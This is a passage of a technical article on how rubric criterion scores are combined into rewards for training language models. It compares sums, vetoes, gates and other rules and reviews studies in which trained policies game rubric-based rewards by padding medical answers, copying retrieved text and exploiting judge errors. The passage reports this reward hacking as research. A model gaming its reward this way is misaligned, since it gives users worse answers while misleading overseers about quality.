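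Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of its score an answer could keep if it met every criterion except one that most of the panel considered essential. In the original 60 rubrics, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight would keep an average of 95 per cent. The correct dose has one of the two largest weights in the bicarbonate rubric, but an answer whose only fault was the wrong dose would still score 0.77.

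## Rules that limit compensation

If a developer thinks a wrong dose should disqualify an answer regardless of its other scores, they can raise the weight on the dose criterion or replace the sum with another rule.

### What compensation means

A rule *compensates* for a loss on one criterion if gains on other criteria could bring the answer back to at least its old place in the ranking. A rule is compensatory if it compensates for every loss, provided the other scales leave room for large enough gains. It is non-compensatory if, for at least one loss, no gains on other criteria would be enough, however large.

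A weighted sum with positive weights is compensatory, meaning that a higher score on one criterion can offset a lower score on another. Taking the minimum, which scores an answer by its lowest criterion, prevents this. Answer B scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for both completeness and clarity, so its result is 3. If its accuracy drops to 2, its result also drops to 2, and no improvement in the other two scores can raise it. However, the minimum doesn't change when a higher score falls, unless that score falls below the lowest one. Answer A scores 5, 2 and 3 on the same criteria, so its accuracy could fall to 2 without changing its result.

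The table applies seven rules to A, B and C (2, 5 and 5). All weights are 1, every pass mark is 3, and accuracy comes first in the priority order.

| Rule | Formula | Scale information it needs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | sum of w_i x_i | steps comparable in size across criteria | C (12) |
| Geometric mean | (x_1 × x_2 × x_3)^(1/3) | a true zero on every criterion | C (3.68) |
| Minimum | smallest x_i | levels comparable across criteria | B (3) |
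| Pass marks | pass if every x_i ≥ c_i | order within each criterion, and a pass mark for each | B (the only pass) |
| Veto on accuracy | 0 if accuracy is below 3, otherwise the sum | the same as the sum, and a cut-off for accuracy | B (11) |
| Strict priority | compare accuracy; use completeness, then clarity, to break ties | order within each criterion | A (5 for accuracy) |
| Distance from an ideal | √(sum of w_i (5 − x_i)²), smaller is better | steps comparable in size across criteria | B (2.45) |

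Strict priority needs the least information about the scales but is also the most extreme rule. An answer scoring 5, 1 and 1 would beat one scoring 4, 5 and 5.

The geometric mean works without comparable units, because doubling every accuracy score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it requires a true zero, which levels numbered from 1 to 5 don't have. If the developer numbers the same levels from 0 to 4, the products for A, B and C change from 30, 48 and 50 to 8, 18 and 16, and B overtakes C. The ranking by weighted sum stays the same, because every total falls by 3.

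Three of the rules belong to one family, the power means:

((x_1^p + x_2^p + x_3^p) / 3)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls toward negative infinity. C scores highest until p drops to about −0.16, and B scores highest below that. For any fixed p, the power mean gives the same ranking as a sum of transformed scores (logarithms, for the geometric mean). A developer can therefore limit compensation while still summing scores, by making the steps at the bottom of each scale larger than those at the top.

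### Why no weights put B first

B wins under four of the seven rules, but no weighted sum of the raw scores with non-negative weights ranks it strictly first. This is because the mix described earlier, one third of A's scores plus two thirds of C's, scores at least as high as B on every criterion. At best, B ties with A and C, and only if clarity has zero weight and the other two weights are equal.

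This result depends on B's exact scores and on the numbers assigned to the levels. If B scored 5 for clarity instead of 4, it would win under some weights, such as 1.1 for accuracy and 1 for each of the others. Under the earlier uneven numbering of 0, 1, 6, 7, 8, B came first with equal weights. A developer who prefers balanced answers and finds that no weights make them win should reconsider the level values before giving up on addition.

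### When a weight becomes a veto

When all criteria are yes/no and the other weights are positive, a developer can make a critical criterion act as a veto by giving it a weight W greater than S, the sum of the other weights. Every answer that meets the critical criterion then outranks every answer that fails it. This is because the best failing answer meets all the other criteria and scores S, while the worst passing answer meets none of them and scores W. If W equals S, these two answers tie, and if W is smaller, the failing answer scores higher.

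In the bicarbonate rubric, the correct dose has a weight of 5 and the other positive weights add up to 17. An answer with the correct dose can also lose a point for omitting the warning, so the dose would need a weight above 18 to guarantee that an answer with the correct dose outranks one without it. If a rubric has several critical criteria, each critical weight must exceed the sum of the non-critical weights to guarantee that an answer that passes all the critical criteria outranks one that fails any of them.

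Some systems enforce the veto directly. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, multiplies the weighted score by 0 if the agent fails any mandatory criterion and by 1 otherwise. Its single-turn version subtracts 1 for each mandatory failure and raises any negative result to 0. This has the same effect because the weighted score never exceeds 1. *CARE* (2026), a training method that adds criteria against reward hacking, likewise multiplies the reward by the product of the yes/no verdicts on those criteria.

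A rule that developers call a veto may still let high scores on other criteria offset a failure. In *OG-Rank*, Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rank the tests and treatments that a clinician might order. A judge scores each output on five groups of checks, and a formula converts each group's result to a number from −3 to 3. The weights are 3 for the decision, 2 for safety, and 1.5 each for clinical soundness, specificity and format. A catastrophic safety failure triggers a "hard veto", but this only sets the safety score to −3.

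An output that fails on safety but gets full marks elsewhere earns 3 × 7.5 − 3 × 2 = 16.5. A safe, clinically sound output that has the right decision but fails every check on specificity and format earns 3 × 6.5 − 3 × 3 = 10.5. The unsafe output scores higher because the weight on safety is 2 and the other weights add up to 7.5.

### Gates in evaluation and training

A *gate* changes or blocks a score when a condition fails. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert a written rubric into a fixed diagram of calculations before anyone sees the answers. For example, the diagram might average factuality and completeness, then cap the result if the judge finds a safety failure. The judge decides whether the answer is safe, but software applies the cap, so the judge can't skip it or let a good explanation override it. Software also checks that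 the diagram can run, but nobody checks whether it matches the rubric's meaning.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Half of the reward depends on the final answer and half on a weighted rubric. Some criteria describe pitfalls, such as mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. If the judge confirms a pitfall, the response loses both halves of the reward, even if its final answer is correct. A failed call to the judge doesn't count as a confirmed pitfall.

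Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two score at least 0.5 but below 1. Otherwise it is the weighted sum. The method stretches scores within the group of answers before applying this rule, so whether an answer gets a reward of 0 can depend on the other answers. Suppose the stretching threshold is 0.5 and three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on an essential criterion. Stretching lowers the 0.6 to 0.33, so that answer gets a reward of 0. If the weakest answer had scored 0.5 instead, the 0.6 would have stayed at 0.6.

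### Distance from an ideal profile

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, replace the weighted average with a measure of distance. A judge compares every pair of answers in a group on each criterion, which gives each answer a win rate per criterion (its Borda count divided by the number of rivals). The method rescales the win rates on each criterion and multiplies them by weights. The best value on each criterion makes up a positive ideal profile, and the worst value on each makes up a negative one. If D⁺ is an answer's distance from the positive ideal and D⁻ its distance from the negative one, then

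reward = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Shen and colleagues give an example with eight answers and three criteria in which the weighted average scores one answer 0.670 and another 0.623. The distance formula reverses their order, scoring the first 0.607 and the second 0.669. They argue that a weighted average lets a gain on one criterion cancel a loss on another, while distances preserve the difference between the two profiles.

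However, the formula doesn't reliably favour balanced answers. A wins every comparison on accuracy and loses the rest, C does the opposite, and B wins half of its comparisons on each criterion. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.41 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.59 for C. B's reward is 0.50 under any positive weights, because B is halfway between the two ideals. A is as far from the positive ideal as C is from the negative one, and vice versa, so their rewards add up to 1. At least one of them therefore always gets 0.50 or more, which means B can never rank strictly first.

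B won in the earlier table, where only the distance from the ideal counted. Squaring the shortfalls penalises one large weakness more than several small ones. But the distance from the negative ideal also rewards one large strength more than several small ones, and here the two effects cancel.

The result also depends on the method's weights, which come partly from the rubric and partly from the group of answers. The group's weights are higher for criteria that separate the answers widely and don't duplicate other criteria. If the rubric's weights are all equal, the combined weights equal the group's weights. For A, B and C, these are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the others, because accuracy ranks the answers in the opposite order to the other two criteria. The rewards become 0.59, 0.50 and 0.41, so A ranks first.

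### Comparisons that isolate the rule

Most available experiments changed something else along with the rule. The table gives one result from each experiment. The scores come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | Baseline | With the rule | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gating (Lv and colleagues) | 66.4 | 64.0 | nothing |
| Distance from ideals (Shen and colleagues) | 59.83 | 63.02 | the scaling of the win rates |
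| Graph with gates (Chen and colleagues) | 44.26 | 50.05 | other steps in the graph, and the final rounding |
| Veto on pitfalls (Tian and colleagues) | 66.25 | 67.74 | the baseline had no rubric |
| Gate on essential criteria (Yu and colleagues) | 76.4 | 78.1 | the baseline had no rubric |

The last two rows don't show whether a veto helps, because the gain may come entirely from having a rubric. Tian and colleagues also tried a version that gives separate credit for each criterion, which scored 68.04, but no reported comparison removes only the veto.

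Chen and colleagues applied both methods to the same verdicts, so the judge's behaviour can't explain the difference. The table shows the percentage of answers given exactly the same rating as the reference, for the dataset with the largest gain. On three other datasets the gains were 0.36, 2.60 and 3.26 points. But the rank correlation with the reference ratings changed by less than 0.02 on all four datasets, and on one it fell. The graphs therefore mainly helped place answers at the right level, which matters for a benchmark that reports levels. GRPO would gain little from this, because it depends on how answers compare with one another.

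Shen and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the distance formula. Both versions used the same kind of pairwise judgements, the same method for setting weights and the same 8-billion-parameter policy model. However, replacing the method's weights with the rubric's stated ones lowered the score to 60.24, almost as much as replacing the distance formula with an average did. The same model served as judge in training and evaluation, so part of either gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Since the formula doesn't consistently favour balanced answers, its success is weak evidence against compensation.

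Only Lv and colleagues' comparison changes the scoring rule while holding everything else fixed. In it, the ordinary sum outperformed their gated rule on all three benchmarks with both policies. Their gates are unusual, however, because HealthBench rubrics average almost as many links between criteria (10.92) as criteria (11.48). The result is evidence against gating many criteria automatically, but weaker evidence about a veto that a clinician places on one dangerous error.

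Lv and colleagues also varied how their softer method, GEAR, treats a criterion that depends on several conditions. GEAR scored 72.6 when it multiplied the support from each condition, so that one weak condition lowered the credit even if the others held. It scored 70.5 with a geometric mean of the support, 69.4 with an ordinary average, and 68.8 with the support from the strongest condition alone. The versions that let strong conditions make up for weak ones did worse, but all of them beat the plain sum.

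### The cost of one wrong verdict

Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge wrongly fails the best one on a criterion worth 0.2. With correct verdicts, GRPO would give that answer an advantage of +1.34. If the criterion scores are summed, the error lowers its reward to 0.7 and its advantage to 0. If the criterion carries a veto, the error lowers its reward to 0 and its advantage to −1.69. The veto also raises the worst answer's advantage from −1.34 to +0.24, so training makes that answer more likely.

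A judge's errors accumulate as a rubric adds vetoes. Yu and colleagues' judge was right on 95.0 per cent of individual criteria, but it scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3 per cent of answers, even though their rubrics averaged about three criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a faultless answer has a 70 per cent chance of passing a rubric with seven vetoes.

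A veto also can't stop an answer that fools the judge. In a test with deliberately bad answers, Yu and colleagues' judge had a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent on irrelevant answers but 18.0 per cent on answers designed to exploit its weaknesses. Vetoes are therefore safest on criteria that software can check. *Bank-World* uses software to check all 25 of its required-action criteria, and a failed check overrides any other verdict.

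Medical schools face a similar choice when they combine examinations. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* describes the two main options. Compensatory scoring bases the result on one combined mark, while conjunctive scoring requires a pass in every part. Educators often believe strongly that students should pass each part, but statistical studies have tended to find compensatory scoring more reliable.

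Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written examinations and a practical one. Each examination had a respectable reliability of above 0.75. The researchers measured the reliability of the overall decision with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They estimated a kappa of only 0.49 between the decision and whether students truly met the standard, and 0.47 between the decisions from two equivalent sets of examinations.

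The conjunctive rule only partly explains the low kappa, which was also low for each examination separately. Only seven students failed any part, and kappa tends to be low when failures are rare. Rarity would also affect a veto on a rare, dangerous error, where even a generally accurate judge may fail more good answers than bad ones. If 1 per cent of answers contain the error and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, both on answers with the error and on those without it, about 84 per cent of its vetoes are mistakes.

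Students could also retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues estimated that, if students learned nothing between attempts, only about half of those below the standard would fail overall. Lenient retake rules can therefore undo much of the strictness that separate pass marks are meant to provide.

### Arbitrary cut-offs

A pass mark replaces an exchange rate with another number that someone has to justify, and the choice of that number can change which answer wins. The accuracy veto in the table of rules uses a pass mark of 3, and B wins. With a pass mark of 2, all three answers pass and C wins on total score. With a pass mark of 4, A wins because it is the only answer that passes.

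The number of passes required also matters. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an examination in which 13 trainee surgeons performed eight procedures. Nine passed on their total marks, and the same number passed when they also had to pass at least half of the procedures. Only one trainee passed all eight, so requiring a pass on every procedure would have failed the other 12.

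Cut-offs can also reintroduce the assumption of equal steps. Many clinical examinations calculate pass marks by a method that treats examiners' overall ratings as evenly spaced. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* surveyed 120 examiners and found that they didn't see the ratings as evenly spaced. Using the spacing they described raised the pass mark at all 94 stations, but it raised the overall pass mark by only about one percentage point, which affected few students. The effect would be larger at a school that required students to pass individual stations, because that rule avoids adding the marks together but makes the result more sensitive to uneven steps.

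Experts can set cut-offs more carefully by discussing their judgements and checking them against real results. In *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, experienced clinical teachers set new pass marks this way. The new marks substantially reduced the failure rate, with no sign that the decisions had become less sound. A developer could similarly ask clinicians to describe a barely acceptable answer for each critical criterion and set the cut-off at that level.

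### Ties that leave nothing to learn from

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and strict rules remove many of them. If the reward is the lowest criterion score, A and C tie at 2, and so would an answer with 2 on every criterion, although C scores higher than that answer on completeness and clarity. Fan and colleagues note that converting each judgement to yes or no produces many ties. Requiring a yes on every criterion produces more.

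Suppose a rubric has seven yes/no criteria, and the policy meets each one 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 8 per cent of answers meet all seven, and there is a 25 per cent chance that no answer in a group of 16 does. If the reward is 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, all the answers in such a group get 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, even if some missed only one criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead applies the all-or-nothing condition to groups of criteria within a rubric, so an answer can pass some groups and fail others.

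A veto can avoid ties. If *Bank-World* subtracted 1 for each mandatory failure and kept negative results, every answer that passed would still outrank every answer that failed, and an answer with one failure would outrank an answer with two. The drawback is that GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average. If every other answer in the group has two dangerous errors, an answer with one gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

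### When compensation is right

A rule that limits compensation protects every criterion it covers, including trivial ones. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.05 for formatting, on scales with a true zero. Under the geometric mean, raising formatting by 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising accuracy by 0.16, because both are increases of 20 per cent. The policy would get more reward for fixing the formatting than for correcting a substantial error. An ordinary average with suitable weights would reverse this incentive.

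The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries, combines scores for health, education and income. In 2010 the programme replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean, so that strength in one area would no longer fully make up for weakness in another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher average than one with 0.65 in all three (0.70 against 0.65), but a lower geometric mean (0.62 against 0.65).

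The change made the choice of zero more important. The health score starts from a life expectancy of 20 years. Suppose life expectancy is 60 in one country and 75 in another. Their education scores are equal, and the first country's income score is one and a half times the second's. With zero at 20 years, the first country's health score is 40/55 of the second's, and the first country ranks higher. With zero at 40 years, it is 20/35, and the second country ranks higher. The upper end of the scale doesn't affect this ranking, because changing it multiplies both health scores by the same number.

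With the geometric mean, the Human Development Index still has exchange rates between areas, but they depend on each country's scores. If a country scores 0.05 for income and 0.5 for health, a gain of 0.01 in income counts as much as a gain of 0.1 in health. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that this version of the index put a very low value on an extra year of life in the poorest countries. A rule designed to protect the weakest area can therefore undervalue an area that matters more.

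Some examinations limit compensation only where a failure is dangerous. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a test for health workers in Nigeria who were learning to insert a contraceptive device. To pass, a trainee had to correctly perform every critical step on a 62-item checklist and at least 80 per cent of the other steps. Correct steps could therefore make up for a few minor errors, but not for a missed critical step.

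A rubric can combine the two rules in the same way. In the bicarbonate rubric, a veto on the dose alone would reduce the reward for an answer with the wrong dose from 0.77 to 0. An answer whose only failure was not explaining the partial correction would keep its 0.82.

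## Evidence that models exploit the sum

Changing the scoring rule can change which of several finished answers ranks first. During training, the policy also changes its answers to raise the total. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls or stops improving. With a rubric, reward hacking can happen in three ways, each with a different remedy.

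| How reward rises without quality | Example from the bicarbonate question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the judge | The answer recommends "careful dosing", and the judge credits it with the correct dose | a better judge |
| Using an omission | The answer cites an invented guideline, which no criterion forbids | more criteria |
| Trading criteria | The answer gives the wrong dose but makes up the points with its explanation and calculation | a different formula |

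Of these three problems, only trading a loss on one criterion for a gain on another comes from summing the scores. A policy can fool a judge under any formula, and no formula can count a quality that the rubric leaves out. The three are hard to separate because one long answer can involve all of them.

### Every criterion pays a fixed rate

Let p_i be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i, and let W be the sum of the positive weights. Unless the floor at 0 applies, the expected reward is

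(sum of w_i p_i) / W

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to p_i is w_i / W. It does not depend on how hard the criterion is, how often the policy already meets it, or how bad the rest of the answer is. A training update changes the expected reward by the sum of (w_i / W) × (change in p_i), so difficulty matters only because some probabilities are easier to raise than others, and the quickest gains come from criteria that the policy can easily learn to meet.

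In the bicarbonate rubric, the correct dose has a weight of 5 out of 22 and the explanation of the partial correction a weight of 4. Suppose the same amount of training could raise either the probability of a correct dose from 40 to 45 per cent or the probability of the explanation from 20 to 80 per cent. The first change adds 0.011 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.109, almost ten times as much.

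Learning the easy things first does no harm by itself. A correct dose still raises the sum, so training doesn't tend to make doses worse unless something else earns more points and interferes with getting the dose right. For example, a long list of extra advice can earn several points while making the one instruction the patient needs hard to find. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the fixed rate as an argument about the objective rather than a proof of what training will do, and then tests it.

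### A higher score and a worse answer

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of generated rubrics. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge model, Doubao-mini, marked each answer yes or no on about 30 criteria. GRPO trained the model for 300 steps, using the normalised weighted sum of these marks as the reward. Each result is an average over three training runs.

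A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained policies on HealthBench in two ways. *Rubric coverage*, the score developers usually publish, uses the criteria written for each question. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

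The smaller model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion rules out a referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

Two judges also compared answers without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers 65.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 93.6 per cent of the time. No clinicians rated these answers. On another set of answers, which physicians had already labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched their labels almost as well as the average physician (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but the gap was wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

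The size of the drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, measured a drop of 8.2 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured 28.1. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria before training and about 45 per cent after. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model exploiting the training judge's errors.

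### Grouping criteria that must hold together

In ProRubric, the paper's remedy, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups once, before training. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, and a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Unlike GEAR, ProRubric doesn't need links between criteria. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains.

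Grouping criteria changes how much the expected reward rises as the policy becomes more likely to meet each one. If the policy meets the criteria independently, this rate is the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probabilities of meeting all the other criteria in the group. Suppose one group contains the correct dose (weight 5), the explanation (4) and the warning about overcorrection (1), out of a total weight of 23. If the policy gives the explanation and the warning 90 per cent of the time each, but the correct dose only 40 per cent of the time, the rate is 0.35 for the dose and 0.16 for the explanation, compared with 0.22 and 0.17 under the sum. The drawback is that when the policy fails most of the criteria in a group, improving on any one of them adds little reward.

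The reward still adds up the group scores, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another. In the paper's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups, weighted 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible diagnoses, 36 for tests and 20 for communication. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency could still earn 75 per cent of the reward.

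The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They also tried keeping every criterion's original wording and telling the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped verbatim | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
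| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer scores higher if it drops its key recommendation and names one more item. Grouping the criteria verbatim mainly removes the reward for naming individual items, and it doesn't increase the penalty for omitting the recommendation. Even under ProRubric, deleting the recommendation lowers the score by only 2.2 points.

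### What changed the result and what did not

The researchers then trained the smaller model again under several variations. The KL penalty in the table lowers the reward when the policy's word probabilities move away from the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
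| Same criteria, grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
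| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria verbatim recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and replacing the separate verdicts with one holistic score recovered nearly 40 per cent. The worst of the three runs with verbatim groups (31.9) scored higher than the best run with the sum (28.4). The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 with the sum, 40.9 with verbatim groups, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score. But on fixed answers, combining the same verdicts differently had barely changed agreement with people's preferences.

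These results don't favour strict grouping over gentler rules. Partial credit, which scores each group on four levels, did as well as all-or-nothing credit. So did the holistic score, although it lets the judge offset a weakness with a strength. With a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, which probably explains the lower coverage. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, ProRubric scored 20.3, slightly below the two simpler alternatives, verbatim groups (22.4) and the holistic score (21.6), but above the sum (14.4).

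The experiments with grouped and holistic scores changed how the judge scored answers as well as the formula. In both, the judge combined the criteria into a single verdict, while under the sum it gave a separate verdict on each criterion. A judge that gives one overall score can also mark an answer down for rambling, even if no criterion mentions it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the change in judging.

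Halving the length limit left appropriateness almost unchanged, so the extra length alone can't explain the fall. But answers under the lower limit were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every policy that stayed near the untrained model's appropriateness also wrote short answers. Under the sum, the stronger KL penalty recovered most of the lost appropriateness by preventing most of the learning. ProRubric with a weaker penalty achieved nearly the same appropriateness and higher coverage.

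ProRubric remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, though it scored higher on coverage. Judges without a rubric disagreed about which model's answers were better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 per cent.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, did better than either on this measure. The examples came from RubricHub, which had kept the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. Choosing examples by rubric score was evidently much safer here than training a model to keep raising the score. However, fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MedQA, a medical examination, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

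### Why writing improved

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and writing, using 200 test questions per domain. In these domains, they measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table also shows how two edits to the untrained model's answers changed the summed score.

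| Domain | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine lost the most, and it is also where naming an item raises the score most. Science criteria require things like a derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning a term, so the researchers attribute the smaller loss there to real but excessive detail. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered little of that loss, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered most of it. In science, therefore, the wording of the criteria matters as well as how they are combined.

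The writing result is harder to explain. The writing rubric rewarded extra substance almost as much as the medical one did, yet appropriateness rose. The paper suggests that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but doesn't settle the question. Writing also started from the lowest score, 38.9, which left the most room for improvement. Both the rubrics and the tasks differ between domains, so four domains are not enough to tell which difference matters.

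Whether the science answers got worse depends on how completeness is weighed against repetition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's science answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 blind comparisons, although it scored them lower for appropriateness on the four criteria. The trained policy's answers were more complete but more repetitive. Avoiding repetition accounts for a quarter of the appropriateness score, but it evidently counted for less when the judge compared whole answers. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers.

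### The rival explanation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported the same kind of reversal and attributed it to incomplete rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92 per cent of criteria. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they were given the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they were not.

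On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Errors by the judge don't easily explain this result, because the same panel gave both sets of preferences.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6 per cent. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but it can hardly list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational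 and comes from one training run per set-up.

Models can exploit what a reward omits even when it has only one criterion and there is nothing to trade off. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved passages and earn reward for the share of their sentences that the passages support. Copying a sentence from a passage almost guarantees support, and the reward has no criterion for original wording. Training raised the share of copied text in Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8 to 72.8 per cent and cut the average answer from 74 words to 14.

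Attempts to stop the copying made the model refuse more questions. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers had less content. With a penalty on copying, the model declined most questions. Under the paper's own reward, a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. This is a joint condition like ProRubric's, so limiting how much one criterion can compensate for another can help with omissions too.

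### Telling the two explanations apart

If quality falls because the rubric omits criteria, adding them to an ordinary sum should fix the problem. If summing is the cause, quality should fall even when the rubric covers everything that matters, and a different formula should prevent the fall.

A partial test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some support to both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as verbatim grouping did. Added to ProRubric, the criterion raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. That is close to the 45.0 expected if the criterion's 8.2-point gain and ProRubric's 10.8-point gain were independent, so the two remedies seem to correct mostly different problems. The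 researchers don't count the criterion as part of ProRubric because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria in the test.

Another result is harder to reconcile with trading. In the version with new weights, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. If the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5 to about 38 per cent of the positive total. Higher weights on the important criteria should discourage a policy from trading them away, but appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Perhaps the training judge already accepted buried or incomplete versions of the key advice, in which case a higher weight would only have increased the reward for them.

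The test scores also suggest that the choice of criteria matters. Coverage and appropriateness are both weighted sums, calculated the same way by the same judge, but they moved in opposite directions because they add up different criteria.

If models trade important criteria for easy ones, the separate verdicts should show important criteria failing more often as easy ones succeed more often. Mahmoud and colleagues' data show only weak signs of this. Under the stronger judges, success rose for every type of "contains" criterion, including demanding ones that require a specific factual statement (from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent). It fell only for criteria that forbid something (from 59.4 to 53.0 per cent), which carried 5 per cent of the weight. Averages over whole categories could still hide losses on a few critical criteria.

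A cleaner experiment would train four policies, two with the original rubrics and two with rubrics to which clinicians had added the missing faults. A strong judge would give a separate verdict on every criterion. Within each pair, software would add the verdicts for one policy and, for the other, require every criterion in a group to be satisfied. Better results from the fuller rubrics would point to omissions as the cause, and better results from the grouped formula to summing.

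It matters that software does the combining, because judges are poor at assessing joint requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 criteria that a training judge had credited and the whole panel had rejected. The most common error, at 32.9 per cent, was to accept one part of a requirement and overlook another.

### Fooling the judge

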